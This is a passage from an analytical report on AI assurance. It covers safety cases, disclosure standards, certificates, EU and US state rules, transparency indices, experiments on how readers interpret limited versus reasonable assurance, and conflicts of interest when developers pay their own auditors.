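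The review of the Gemini case is better evidence, but for the narrower claim that outsiders can find important gaps in an argument once a developer has written it down. It does not show that the same people would have found fewer gaps in an ordinary technical report, or that anyone made a better decision afterwards. Researchers could fairly easily test whether safety cases help reviewers find more gaps by planting flaws in a set of evidence, giving some reviewers a safety case and others an ordinary report, and counting the flaws each group found.

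Length is a more immediate problem. Anthropic's first Risk Report, from February 2026, is more than 100 pages long, and a full safety case could be longer. Barrett, Fox and colleagues recommend showing executives the level of confidence in each part of a case visually instead of in text. That would help executives find the weak points, but it wouldn't help them judge whether the specialists had missed any.

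A written safety case used to be decent evidence that at least the people who wrote it understood the system. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this is no longer safe to assume, because people work under time pressure and AI can write a coherent document that nobody has thought through. They want the decision-maker to sign a statement of what they do and don't understand. An assessor would then check whether the decision-maker could explain the argument, reason with it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have designed such tests but have not yet tried them on real decision-makers.

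They also found that frontier developers do not currently provide safety cases that their customers could include in their own. This gap would affect the pharmacy, because a company that builds on a frontier model needs assurance about that model, just as an auditor does.

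## The view that standard disclosures and certificates can inform users

The pharmacy, if it were choosing among three chatbots, would struggle to compare even excellent safety cases, because each developer would have chosen its own top claim and evidence. Some specialists therefore want every developer to report the same things in the same form, or want products to carry a mark that means the same thing everywhere. American car manufacturers, for example, measure fuel economy and report it to the Environmental Protection Agency in a standard format, so a buyer can compare two cars without hiring an engineer.

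Standard disclosures and certificates cost users little because users don't have to commission an assessment. But they depend on developers to supply the information, and developers with bad results have a reason to withhold them.

### Why sellers might disclose voluntarily

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued separately in 1981 that sellers should not gain by withholding information about quality. In a hypothetical market, many vendors sell CV-screening tools whose quality ranges evenly from 0 to 100. Each vendor knows its tool's quality and can prove it for free. Buyers can't tell the silent vendors apart, so they value each one's tool at the average quality of the silent group.

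| Round | Quality of silent vendors | Value buyers put on a silent vendor | Vendors who gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 100 | 50 | Those above 50 |
| 2 | 0 to 50 | 25 | Those between 25 and 50 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | Those between 12.5 and 25 |

If buyers assume that an undisclosed score is average, say 50 out of 100, a vendor whose tool scores 80 will publish its score, as will every other vendor above 50. Buyers then realise that the remaining tools score only 25 on average, so a vendor at 40 has a reason to publish too. This continues until only the worst vendor has nothing to gain from disclosing. Economists call this process "unraveling". If it worked in practice, governments would not need to require disclosure, and an employer could assume that any vendor that didn't publish its score had a terrible tool.

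*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight conditions that must hold for the basic argument to work. The AI market fails to meet several of them.

Buyers must be able to verify what vendors tell them. If a vendor at 20 can claim to be at 90 undetected, buyers should ignore all such claims and value every tool at 50. Disclosure therefore can't entirely replace the other kinds of assurance, because somebody still has to check the claims or punish false ones.

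Disclosure must also be free for every vendor to disclose. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, proving it costs a vendor the equivalent of 10 points, and vendors with quality below t stay silent. Buyers then value a silent vendor at t/2. A vendor at t does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so t − 10 = t/2 and t is 20, which means the bottom fifth of vendors stay silent. If the cost is 25 points, the bottom half do, and at 50 points or more nobody discloses. Buyers may therefore mistake a small vendor with a good tool for one that is hiding a bad tool.

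Buyers also have to notice silence and draw the right conclusion from it. Suppose half of them don't, and value silent vendors' tools at the average of 50. If a silent vendor's price is midway between the two groups' valuations, the threshold t below which vendors stay silent satisfies t = (50 + t/2)/2, so the bottom third of vendors can profitably stay silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experimental game in which players with private information disclosed it when it was favourable and withheld it otherwise. Many of the other players were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they received repeated feedback, and an employer who buys screening software every few years gets hardly any.

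Finally, the argument assumes that quality has one dimension and that sellers know how good their products are. A screening tool can be accurate but insecure and unfair to older applicants, so its vendor can publish the accuracy figure and leave out the rest. The vendor may never have tested for age bias.

A law requiring everyone to disclose can overcome some of these problems but create others. Dranove and Jin point out that a drug company might run fewer studies of side effects if it had to publish them all. Sellers may also invest in whatever they have to report and cut back elsewhere. American hospital report cards seem to have encouraged some providers to avoid the sickest patients. If AI developers had to publish every safety test but could choose which tests to run, they would have an incentive to run fewer.

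### Model cards, system cards and reporting standards

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. Developers of the most advanced models now publish much longer system cards, which also cover dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

These documents have no common format, even when they share a name. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, which hosts models for other developers, and counted 947 different section names. Information about usage appeared under 97 labels.

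Reporting standards are meant to fix this by listing what a card should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria, in six groups, cover the threat that a test relates to, how the tester built and graded it, how the tester got the model to perform at its best, the results, a comparison such as human performance, and what the developer concluded. For example, a report should give the number of questions, the exact model version, and a sample question with an answer. It should also state in advance what result would prove its conclusion wrong.

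Some of these details could help a terrorist. McCaslin and colleagues want the developer to show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. This seems a good compromise, although the reader then has to trust one more organisation.

STREAM covers how a test is reported and deliberately leaves aside whether the test was good. Staufer and colleagues took a broader approach in *Audit Cards* (2025), a checklist for reporting the circumstances of an audit, such as the auditor's resources and access and whether anyone reviewed the work. They found no established standard for reporting these details. Readers need them to interpret a clean audit, because an auditor who had two days and no access to the data would probably have found nothing even if the system had problems.

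### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

A certificate is simpler to use than a card, because the buyer only has to check whether the vendor has one. The best-known certificate for AI is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. The standard covers governance structures, policies, risk management and documentation. A certifier examines these and confirms that the organisation's management system conforms to the standard.

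The certifier does not confirm that any particular AI system works. Brown points out that an audit of the management system will not catch a biased hiring model, and so recommends a technical audit as well. An employer might reasonably prefer a certified vendor, since a company with a working risk process is more likely to notice a problem and fix it. The employer should still ask for the pass rates, and should check the scope printed on the certificate because an organisation can seek certification for only part of its business.

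A certificate means the same thing everywhere only if all certifiers are competent and apply the standard in a similar way. Accreditation is meant to ensure this. In September 2025, UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, reported that seven certifiers were close to completing its accreditation project for ISO/IEC 42001 and that 12 more had applications in progress. Its assessors were watching certifiers at work in the UK, the United States, China and India. Accreditation makes a certificate more dependable, but the certificate still doesn't cover how a system behaves.

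### Conformity assessment and the CE mark

The EU's AI Act comes closer to certifying the product itself. It classes some uses of AI, including recruitment, as high-risk, and sets requirements for systems with those uses in areas such as data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment to show that it meets these requirements. The provider then signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark, which shoppers know from toys and electrical goods.

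The Act lets the vendor of a CV-screening tool do the whole assessment itself, and requires an independent body only in some cases, such as many medical devices. So a CE mark on the tool would be a first-party declaration, though an employer could easily mistake it for a third-party certificate. Regulators could still penalise the vendor if the tool did not conform. But Yorke found that the Act lets providers choose most metrics and thresholds, so two tools could carry the same mark after passing quite different tests.

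European standards bodies are writing technical standards to make the requirements more specific, and a provider that follows them will be legally presumed to comply. These standards were late. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* describes "genuine legal uncertainty" about how companies could demonstrate conformity without them. The EU responded by amending the Act, and the changes came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and those for high-risk AI built into other products will apply from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says one aim of the delay was to give companies access to the standards before the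 rules took effect.

An employer buying a tool therefore can't rely on this system yet. Brown's complaint about missing criteria applies to regulators as much as to accountants, because the EU had a law, a procedure and a mark but still had to wait for someone to define a good enough system.

### Published frameworks and incident reports in California and New York

American states have concentrated on the largest developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and to follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and describing any role outside evaluators played. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why.

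New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million.

These laws partly address the problem of claims that nobody can verify. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that lies in its framework risks a penalty even if no outsider has checked the document. But the deterrent is modest, because a million-dollar penalty is very little to a company with revenue in the billions, and somebody would first have to discover the lie. Neither state requires the kind of independent audit that Illinois will require.

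The laws also standardise the topics of a disclosure more than its content. California's law requires developers to explain how they set their risk thresholds, but it doesn't set the thresholds. Two companies could comply while tolerating very different levels of risk, and a reader would have to compare their frameworks closely to notice.

Incident reports mostly go to government. In California, developers send them to the Office of Emergency Services, which will publish anonymised summaries from 2027. A regulator might learn a lot from the reports, but a buyer will not be able to tell which developer had the incident. Partnership on AI, a non-profit, reviewed how 13 organisations document the effects of their models. It noted a wider trend towards sharing information privately and judged that progress in public reporting was uneven.

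The employer would get little from either law in any case. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A tool that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants falls outside that definition.

### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest measure of disclosure. It scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, of which 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports about their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six.

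The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and the use and effects of their models. They disclosed more about their safety and capability tests, but usually without enough detail for an outsider to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions, which readers need to know because overlap inflates test scores.

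The average had been 58 in 2024. Some of the fall may come from changes to the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* acknowledges this possibility for the indicators, which the researchers rewrote, and they also added new companies. But some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three scorers in 2025, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

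The scores only partly fit the unraveling theory. The three most open companies all sell mainly to businesses, which may be more attentive buyers than the public, although 13 companies are too few to be sure. The theory also predicts that OpenAI, Google and other leading companies would keep disclosing to separate themselves from weaker rivals, but the five that belong to an industry group called the Frontier Model Forum all scored near the middle, and buyers apparently don't penalize them for it. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little to gain from a very high one.

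The index covers companies, and individual test results are even less complete. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that collects public results in one format and applies it to about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where developers and outside parties had published comparable reports, the outside parties had provided 16.6% of these settings and the developers none. The data come from a community database, so a blank may sometimes mean that no one copied a setting across, but that would hardly explain a gap this large.

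Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2% of the pairings of model and benchmark had results from only one party, so readers had nothing to compare them with. When several organisations reported results for the same pairing, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold in about half the cases. If two vendors' scores on a benchmark differ, a buyer may therefore be seeing a difference in how the vendors ran it.

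Coverage is also poor for products built on models. The AI Agent Index, a project led by the University of Cambridge, examined 30 leading AI agents in a study published in February 2026. University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that only four had formal safety and evaluation documents about the agent itself. The employer would learn nothing about the screening tool from the underlying model's system card or from a frontier audit.

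Some developers publish no card. *Position* (2026), a paper on preventing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, checked the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no card. Of the generators with cards, only OpenAI's Sora models had sections dedicated to child safety and child sexual abuse material. *Position* notes that a developer may have safeguards it hasn't documented.

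Readers have to take a good deal on trust in even the best system cards. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a 2026 review by the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI and Google about comparisons between models and about contamination (models having seen test answers). But some of the headline results depended on Anthropic's internal methods, or on configurations that outsiders could not use.

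### Whether a common format exposes weak evidence

Critics object that a developer can complete a standard form with weak or selective evidence. The completed form may make that evidence look better than it is, because readers assume that someone has checked it.

Selective reporting can be hard to spot. A vendor might build ten versions of its screening tool, each right about 90% of the time, and test each on a separate set of 400 CVs. By luck alone, the best of the ten will score about 92% on average. If the vendor publishes that score with the number of CVs and the margin of error, everything on the form is true, but the score still overstates the tool's accuracy. McCaslin and colleagues cite other ways of selecting evidence. A developer might test a model only with its safeguards switched on, which hides what it could do if someone got around them, or compare it with out-of-date scores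 from competitors.

Supporters reply that a common format makes gaps visible, including ones readers might never have thought to ask about. If every vendor has to say how many versions it tested, a vendor that tested ten must disclose that, lie or leave an obvious blank.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, partly tested this reply. They applied STREAM, which all three had helped to write, to reports on three models from spring 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro). For most tests, two of the researchers scored the reporting independently, then all three settled disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. STREAM has 28 criteria, but some are alternatives, so at most 23 could apply at once. Of these, 16 were each at least partly met by one or more reports, and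 no report met the other seven. No report included a sample question or said concretely what would have disproved its conclusions.

Comparing the reports exposed gaps that a reader of only one would probably have missed. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while the other two companies gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the Gemini results and found that the model had beaten the experts on three of six tests and might have matched them on the rest. However, the experts had taken a harder version of the virology test. The original report showed only that the new model was somewhat better than Google's older ones. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the study can't show whether developers report more once a standard exists.

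Critics of this view can point to OpenAI's report that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests no progress. OpenAI had used a version in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, later ran the harder version in which the model must find all the correct answers, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had disclosed which version it used, but a reader needed expert knowledge or a second test to see why that mattered.

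So the supporters' reply works for missing evidence and much less well for poor evidence. Readers can see when a box on a form is blank, but a bad test entered there looks the same to them as a good one. For example, a developer could fill the "bias" box with results from the bias benchmark that ranked models by something closer to reasoning ability. The transparency index has the same limitation, because one of its indicators is whether a company discloses its risk thresholds, and a company with very lax thresholds could meet it.

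Visible gaps in a disclosure also have to matter to someone. In 2024, the index's researchers began asking companies to submit reports, and the companies disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which accounted for much of the rise in the average score from 37 to 58. Asking for specific information evidently works, at least for a while. But a research team that asks once a year has less influence than a customer deciding whether to sign a contract. A large retailer could include STREAM's more general questions in its tender for screening software and refuse to consider vendors who left them blank. A café hiring a weekend assistant couldn't make that demand, so it would depend on the retailer's vendor publishing its answers.

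## Whether readers can tell how much assurance a report gives

Readers can misjudge how much assurance a report gives even when the assessor has measured well and reported honestly. Suppose an auditor questions a vendor's staff, recalculates a few figures, and gives limited assurance on the pass rates of the vendor's screening tool. An employer who thinks the auditor checked everything will trust those pass rates more than the evidence justifies. Readers can make the same mistake with safety cases, system cards and certificates.

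Much of the experimental evidence concerns sustainability reports, in which companies describe topics such as their water use and carbon emissions. Accountants offer limited or reasonable assurance on these reports, just as they could on claims about AI. Researchers usually invent a company, give readers different versions of the accountant's assurance report, and ask how much they believe the company.

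### Experiments on sustainability reports

Hodge, Subramaniam and Stewart (2009), in *Assurance of sustainability reports*, varied whether a report had assurance, the level of assurance, and whether an accountant or a specialist consultant gave it. Readers saw the report as more reliable when it had assurance, but the level made no overall difference. They had more confidence in a top-tier accountancy firm than in a consultant only when the report had reasonable assurance.

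Sheldon and Jenkins (2020), in *The influence of firm performance and (level of) assurance*, tested 153 Americans who had recently bought shares but were not experts on environmental reports. Participants read about the greenhouse gas emissions of a fictional drinks company, which were about 60% better or worse than the industry average. Some also read an accountant's report giving either limited assurance or reasonable assurance, which requires a more thorough check. On a scale from −3 to 3, readers rated the believability of the company's report at 1.77 with no assurance, 1.77 with limited assurance and 1.80 with reasonable assurance. Paying for the more thorough check would therefore have made the company's report almost no more believable to these readers.

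Limited assurance raised believability from 1.44 to 2.08 when the company's news was good. Reasonable assurance raised it only to 1.65, an increase that was not statistically significant.

Sheldon and Jenkins also asked the 67 people who had seen no accountant's report how much anyone had verified the figures. Sixty-two thought there had been some verification, and 52 thought at least a moderate amount. The question itself may have suggested this to them. Still, the theory of voluntary disclosure depends on buyers treating non-disclosure as bad news, and these readers seem to have taken the lack of a report as a sign that somebody had checked the figures.

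Some readers think limited assurance is the higher level, when reasonable assurance is. In *The influence of sustainability assurance report format and level*, Dilla, Janvrin and colleagues (2023) gave 436 American nonprofessional investors a limited or reasonable assurance report on sustainability, either separate from or combined with the assurance report on the company's finances. Investors who saw separate reports found the information more credible, and made higher investment judgements, when the assurance was limited, but the level made no difference when the reports were combined. In an earlier version of the study, *The Influence of Sustainability Assurance Report Level and Format on Investor Judgments*, Janvrin, Dilla and colleagues (2017) reported that participants thought limited assurance conveyed more assurance than reasonable assurance.

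This reversal is understandable. In everyday English, "in our opinion" is a hedge, while "nothing has come to our attention" could suggest an exhaustive search. "Reasonable" also sounds modest for the higher of two levels of assurance. Dilla and colleagues think slight changes in wording could cause the reversal, but their experiment did not isolate which words were responsible.

Other experiments have found that readers can tell the levels apart. The most useful is *Managing Expectations* (Bhaskar, Hales and colleagues, 2025), because it compares readers with the people who write these reports. The participants were 117 MBA students, standing in for ordinary investors, and 110 experienced auditors. Each read an electronics company's account of its water use and an auditor's report giving one of the two levels, then rated their confidence in the account from 1 to 11.

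| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 7.52 | 5.80 | 1.72 |
| MBA students | 7.38 | 6.49 | 0.89 |

The students knew that limited assurance was weaker, but they marked it down only about half as much as the auditors did. The two groups hardly differed on reasonable assurance. Bhaskar and colleagues call the difference at the limited level an "expectation gap". It matters commercially because most companies that buy assurance on sustainability reports choose the limited kind.

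Ratings varied so much within each group that, if they followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen student would be more confident than a randomly chosen auditor only about 60% of the time. The evidence that the gap between the groups depends on the level of assurance is fairly weak, since it passes the usual statistical threshold only in a one-sided test. The auditors' ratings serve as a benchmark because auditors know how much work goes into a limited assurance report, but the ratings may not be correct, since nobody knows how much confidence such a report deserves.

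Financial analysts also seem to notice the level of assurance. Quick and Yalçin (2025), in *The Impact of Combating Bribery and Corruption Report Assurance*, showed Turkish analysts a fictional construction company's report on its efforts against bribery. Of the 116 analysts in the main analysis, 93 saw a version with assurance. They rated that assurance about 5.1 out of 7 when it was reasonable and 4.3 when it was limited. It made no significant difference whether the assurance came from the company's usual auditor or another audit firm.

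### Why the results conflict

The wording of reports explains some of the disagreement. Sheldon and Jenkins describe a 2012 experiment by Low and Boo on sentences that contrast limited and reasonable assurance. Under the rules at the time, a limited assurance report had to mention that a higher level existed, but a reasonable assurance report did not have to mention the lower one. With that wording, only well-informed readers could tell the two reports apart. When Low and Boo put a contrasting sentence in both, less-informed readers could too. Readers normally see only one report, and those who don't know that limited assurance exists learn little from the word "reasonable".

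Format also matters, because readers of a combined report have to remember which level of assurance goes with which set of figures. Participants in the study by Janvrin and colleagues found combined reports harder to understand, which may be why the level had no effect on them.

Readers' expertise is another likely cause, though expert readers don't always react sensibly. Sheldon and Jenkins cite research by Rivière-Giordano and colleagues in which analysts were less likely to recommend a company with a low level of assurance than one with none. Perhaps the analysts wondered why the company hadn't paid for more assurance. Even researchers can confuse the levels. Quick and Yalçin cite Sheldon and Jenkins as having found benefits only from reasonable assurance, but Sheldon and Jenkins found a significant benefit only from limited assurance.

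The most important cause may be how researchers treat participants who misread the report.

| Experiment | What happened to readers who misread the materials | Effect of the level |
|---|---|---|
| Sheldon and Jenkins | Removed if they failed general comprehension checks, but not for mistaking the level | No difference |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | Corrected, then asked again | Reasonable inspired more confidence |
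| Quick and Yalçin | Removed if they were wrong about whether there was assurance, or who gave it | Reasonable inspired more confidence |

Quick and Yalçin began with 237 analysts, 84 of whom gave the wrong answer when asked whether anyone had provided assurance on the bribery report. Another 37 could not correctly name who had. They excluded 29 of the 52 analysts whose materials included no such assurance for failing these checks. The materials mentioned that a large firm audited the company's accounts, so some analysts may have assumed this audit covered bribery too.

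*Investors’ Reaction to Sustainability Disclosures Under Varying Assurance Levels and Assurer Types* (2026) describes an experiment on business students in Egypt. The researchers explained the assurance levels at the start, then excluded 39 of the 87 participants for misidentifying the level they were shown. The remaining 48 clearly preferred reasonable assurance to limited assurance. But each of them had seen both levels, always with limited assurance first, which made the difference easy to notice.

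Excluding inattentive people makes sense if a researcher wants to know how readers respond to a level of assurance they have understood, but it is a poor way to find out whether they understand it. For that question, the 39 excluded students are probably a more important result than the 48 who stayed, because an employer who reads an audit report won't be quizzed on it and given a second try at wrong answers.

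### Labels and warnings on AI systems

Experiments on AI have mostly tested something simpler than an auditor's report. Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, asked 520 people to imagine investing an inheritance through an online bank. One group had an automated adviser with no label. A second was told that a reliable agency had certified the automated adviser's processes as unbiased, and a third was told that a mathematical proof showed the automated adviser would take their preferences into account. The fourth had a certified human adviser.

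Trust in the adviser barely changed with its label, although Tausch and colleagues had expected it to rise from no label to certification to proof. The labels did affect how well people thought they understood the adviser. The median investment was 30% higher with the verified adviser, but this difference may have been due to chance. Trust changed substantially after participants learned whether their investment had succeeded or failed.

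The labels did not address what an investor most wants to know, since an adviser can be free of bias, respect a client's appetite for risk and still lose money. The participants may therefore have understood the labels and decided they were irrelevant. Another reading is that they ignored excellent evidence and overreacted to a single result, which could easily have been luck.

Tausch and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wischnewski and others that found no effect from AI certification labels. Wischnewski's team suggested that labels help only when people's trust in a system is below some threshold. By contrast, seals on shopping websites have raised trust in some studies. A seal could plausibly raise trust more for an unknown online shop than for an adviser at one's own bank.

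Warnings are a harder test, because an honest assessor sometimes has to report problems. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment, one whose plan was published in advance. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic AI system, which tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. Participants saw either no label, a notice that they were talking to an AI, a warning that the AI was sycophantic, or a warning that also described the effects of sycophancy.

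The plain AI notice made no detectable difference. Both sycophancy warnings reduced trust in the system and made people less inclined to use it again, but the effects were small. The largest was a drop of 0.18 standard deviations in moral trust. If the ratings followed a bell curve, there would be only about a 55% chance that a random person from the unlabelled group was more trusting than one who saw that warning. The warnings had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced people.

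So readers can take in a warning and still act much as they would have without it. But the participants had to use the system they were given, whereas an employer who reads a warning before signing a contract can choose another vendor. Warnings may work better at that point than in the middle of a conversation.

### Who did the checking

The public seems to care at least as much about who checked a system as about how. *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024), a study by Thinks Insight & Strategy for the UK government, involved 35 people, who each joined two focus groups a week apart. They wanted an independent assessor with technical expertise, and did not trust assurance that came only from a profit-making developer. Most were satisfied to know that a product had a certificate, and had little interest in the details of the tests. The UK government has since cited the finding about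 who provides assurance as a reason third-party assessors matter.

This seems to conflict with the experiments, in which the type of assurer usually made little difference. Quick and Yalçin found no significant effect, and neither did the Egyptian study. But those experiments compared one outside firm with another, so they couldn't test the focus groups' main objection, which was to developers checking themselves. It is also easier to say in a focus group that independence matters than to look for it in a report.

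Specialists disagree about who the independent body should be. Many people interviewed for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of labels for AI systems, liked the idea of a central certifier, but one thought users should do the certifying democratically.

Relying on a trusted name saves readers a lot of effort, which is much of the reason for having assurance, but they may assume the name covers more than it does. Participants in the UK focus groups mentioned the padlock symbol in web browsers as a sign that a site had been checked and was safe. The padlock indicates that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent site can have one. People could easily make the same mistake with AI and conclude from a certificate for a vendor's management system that the vendor's screening tool is fair.

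### Do the findings apply to people who use AI assurance?

Like the nonprofessional investors, an employer buying a screening tool has to rely on figures it did not produce and does not read assurance reports for a living. The employer has the advantage that it can question the vendor and run a trial before buying, but the subject is harder. Most people know what a litre of water is, but a pass rate means little to someone who doesn't know the fairness criterion used. In a survey of more than 1,000 UK business leaders for DG Cities' *Understanding how we describe trustworthy, responsible and ethical AI*, 44% were not confident that they were meeting regulators' assurance requirements, and a lack of clear terms was a common reason. A typical employer would therefore probably do no better than the MBA students, and perhaps a good deal worse.

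Regulators are closer to the analysts and auditors. They read many reports and can often demand the evidence behind them, so they are less likely to confuse the levels of assurance. A small regulator that is new to AI may lack that experience.

The findings apply least well to job applicants. Unlike an investor, who can decline to invest, an applicant usually can't choose which software screens their CV and may never see a report on it. Applicants need assurance to give them a reason to challenge a decision, and none of these experiments measured whether a report helps with that. Most people in the UK focus groups also struggled to see how technology could produce unfair results in, for example, job applications, although some participants from ethnic minorities and some who were more confident about how AI works were exceptions. A reader who has never considered that software can be biased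 probably won't notice if an auditor didn't check for bias.

### Two versions of one conclusion

Suppose an auditor has given limited assurance on the vendor's pass rates. A conclusion in the usual style might read:

> Based on our limited assurance procedures, nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the vendor's statement of pass rates for January to June is not, in all material respects, in accordance with the criteria in Appendix B.

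An accountant would understand this immediately. The head of recruitment has to work through two negatives, find Appendix B, and know that "limited" is the lower of two grades. The sentence does not give the pass rates. A plainer version might read:

> The vendor calculated that its tool passed 40% of men and 35% of women who applied for graduate jobs here from January to June. We made a limited check of these two figures. We questioned the vendor's staff, recalculated the figures for one of the six months, and found no significant errors. In a fuller check, called reasonable assurance, we would have tested records from the whole period and might have found errors we missed. We did not check results by age, ethnicity or disability, or any version of the tool released after June. The vendor chose us and paid for this work.

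The sentence about the fuller check is there because of Low and Boo's result. A report that gives reasonable assurance should also name the lower level, so that readers of either kind of report know there are two levels. The report lists what the auditor did not check because so many of Sheldon and Jenkins's readers assumed, without any sign of it, that someone had verified the figures. If the vendor also has a management certificate and a security test, the experiments on combined reports suggest keeping the three documents separate. The last sentence gives readers who care about the auditor's independence some information to judge it by.

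The plainer version could not replace the formal one, because assurance standards require particular statements, but an auditor could print it at the top of the report. It is still too long for an applicant, who might instead be told, "An outside auditor, paid by the vendor, made a limited check of results for men and women only." Vendors may well prefer a badge, which is more reassuring.

Reports could also express the level of assurance as a number, which *Bank Directors’ Perceptions of Expanded Auditor's Reports* (2016) suggests might help users of financial statements. But according to ISAE 3000, auditors cannot ordinarily quantify that level, and readers could easily mistake an invented "80% assurance" for the tool's accuracy.

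Researchers could test the two versions quite cheaply by giving each to half of a group of recruiters. Most of the experiments described here measured confidence, which has no correct value. It would be better to ask questions that have right answers, such as whether the auditor would necessarily have noticed if the figures for April were wrong, or whether the auditor checked how the tool treats applicants over 55. The researchers should count everyone's answers, including those of people who weren't paying attention.

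## Whether assessors chosen and paid by developers can be relied on

A reader who understands an assurance report still has to trust whoever wrote it. The vendor of a CV-screening tool usually chooses its own auditor, agrees the fee, and decides whether to hire the same firm next year. Sceptics think this makes assurance mostly a way for companies to protect their reputations.

The sceptics' best-known phrase, "rituals of verification", comes from the accounting scholar Michael Power, who used it to describe audits in 1997. Power was writing about Britain, where auditing had spread from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors couldn't easily judge whether a hospital treated its patients well, so they checked whether it had procedures for checking itself, and hospitals learned to produce the right records. The audits could then reassure people even if patients were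 no better off. Similarly, an auditor might confirm that the vendor of an AI tool holds a monthly fairness meeting and keeps minutes, even if no meeting has ever led to a change in the tool.

In a 2024 review of AI audits, Abeba Birhane and colleagues found that only some had produced the accountability the auditors wanted. Many of the auditors were academics and journalists whom no developer had paid, so payment by developers can't fully explain the failures. An audit can also fail because nobody with power acts on it.

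The CDEI wanted the assurance market to grow but worried about developers paying their own assessors. It warned in 2021 that many AI assurance services focused on the risks that mattered most to a client's reputation, and that companies could commission assurance selectively. It called this "ethics washing".

In the CDEI's two examples of failed assurance, Volkswagen deceived the people who tested its cars, while the credit rating agencies were paid by the companies whose securities they rated. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a study of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the one paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

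Letting a vendor choose its auditor can bias the results even if every auditor is honest. Suppose a tool for screening job applicants falls slightly below an acceptable standard, but the criteria leave room for judgement, so each auditor, judging independently, has a 30% chance of passing it. If the vendor can sound out five auditors and hire the most favourable, the chance that at least one would pass the tool is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The employer would see one clean report and not know that the vendor had approached four other auditors.

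*Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) finds that auditors can face commercial pressure under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires yearly independent audits of very large online platforms and search engines. The DSA bans fees that depend on the result and sets rules on conflicts of interest. But the platform drafts the benchmarks for its own audit, and an auditor who thinks the benchmarks need work can still give a "positive with comments" conclusion. Platforms may therefore prefer auditors who accept undemanding benchmarks.

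The EU added a sentence to the final audit rules that allows a platform's financial auditor to do its DSA audit. Terzis and colleagues ask whether a firm that audits Meta's or Google's accounts would hesitate to criticise its recommendation system. Lead auditors can also subcontract to specialists, who will want more work and whose criticisms the lead auditor could suppress. These arguments are based on incentives and were written before the first audits came out, so they don't prove that any auditor gave in to these pressures.

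### How a certifier can profit by revealing very little

Readers can learn almost nothing from a certifier even if it never lies. In 1999, the economist Alessandro Lizzeri modelled a certifier that knows the quality of every product, reports truthfully, and chooses both its fee and how much to reveal.

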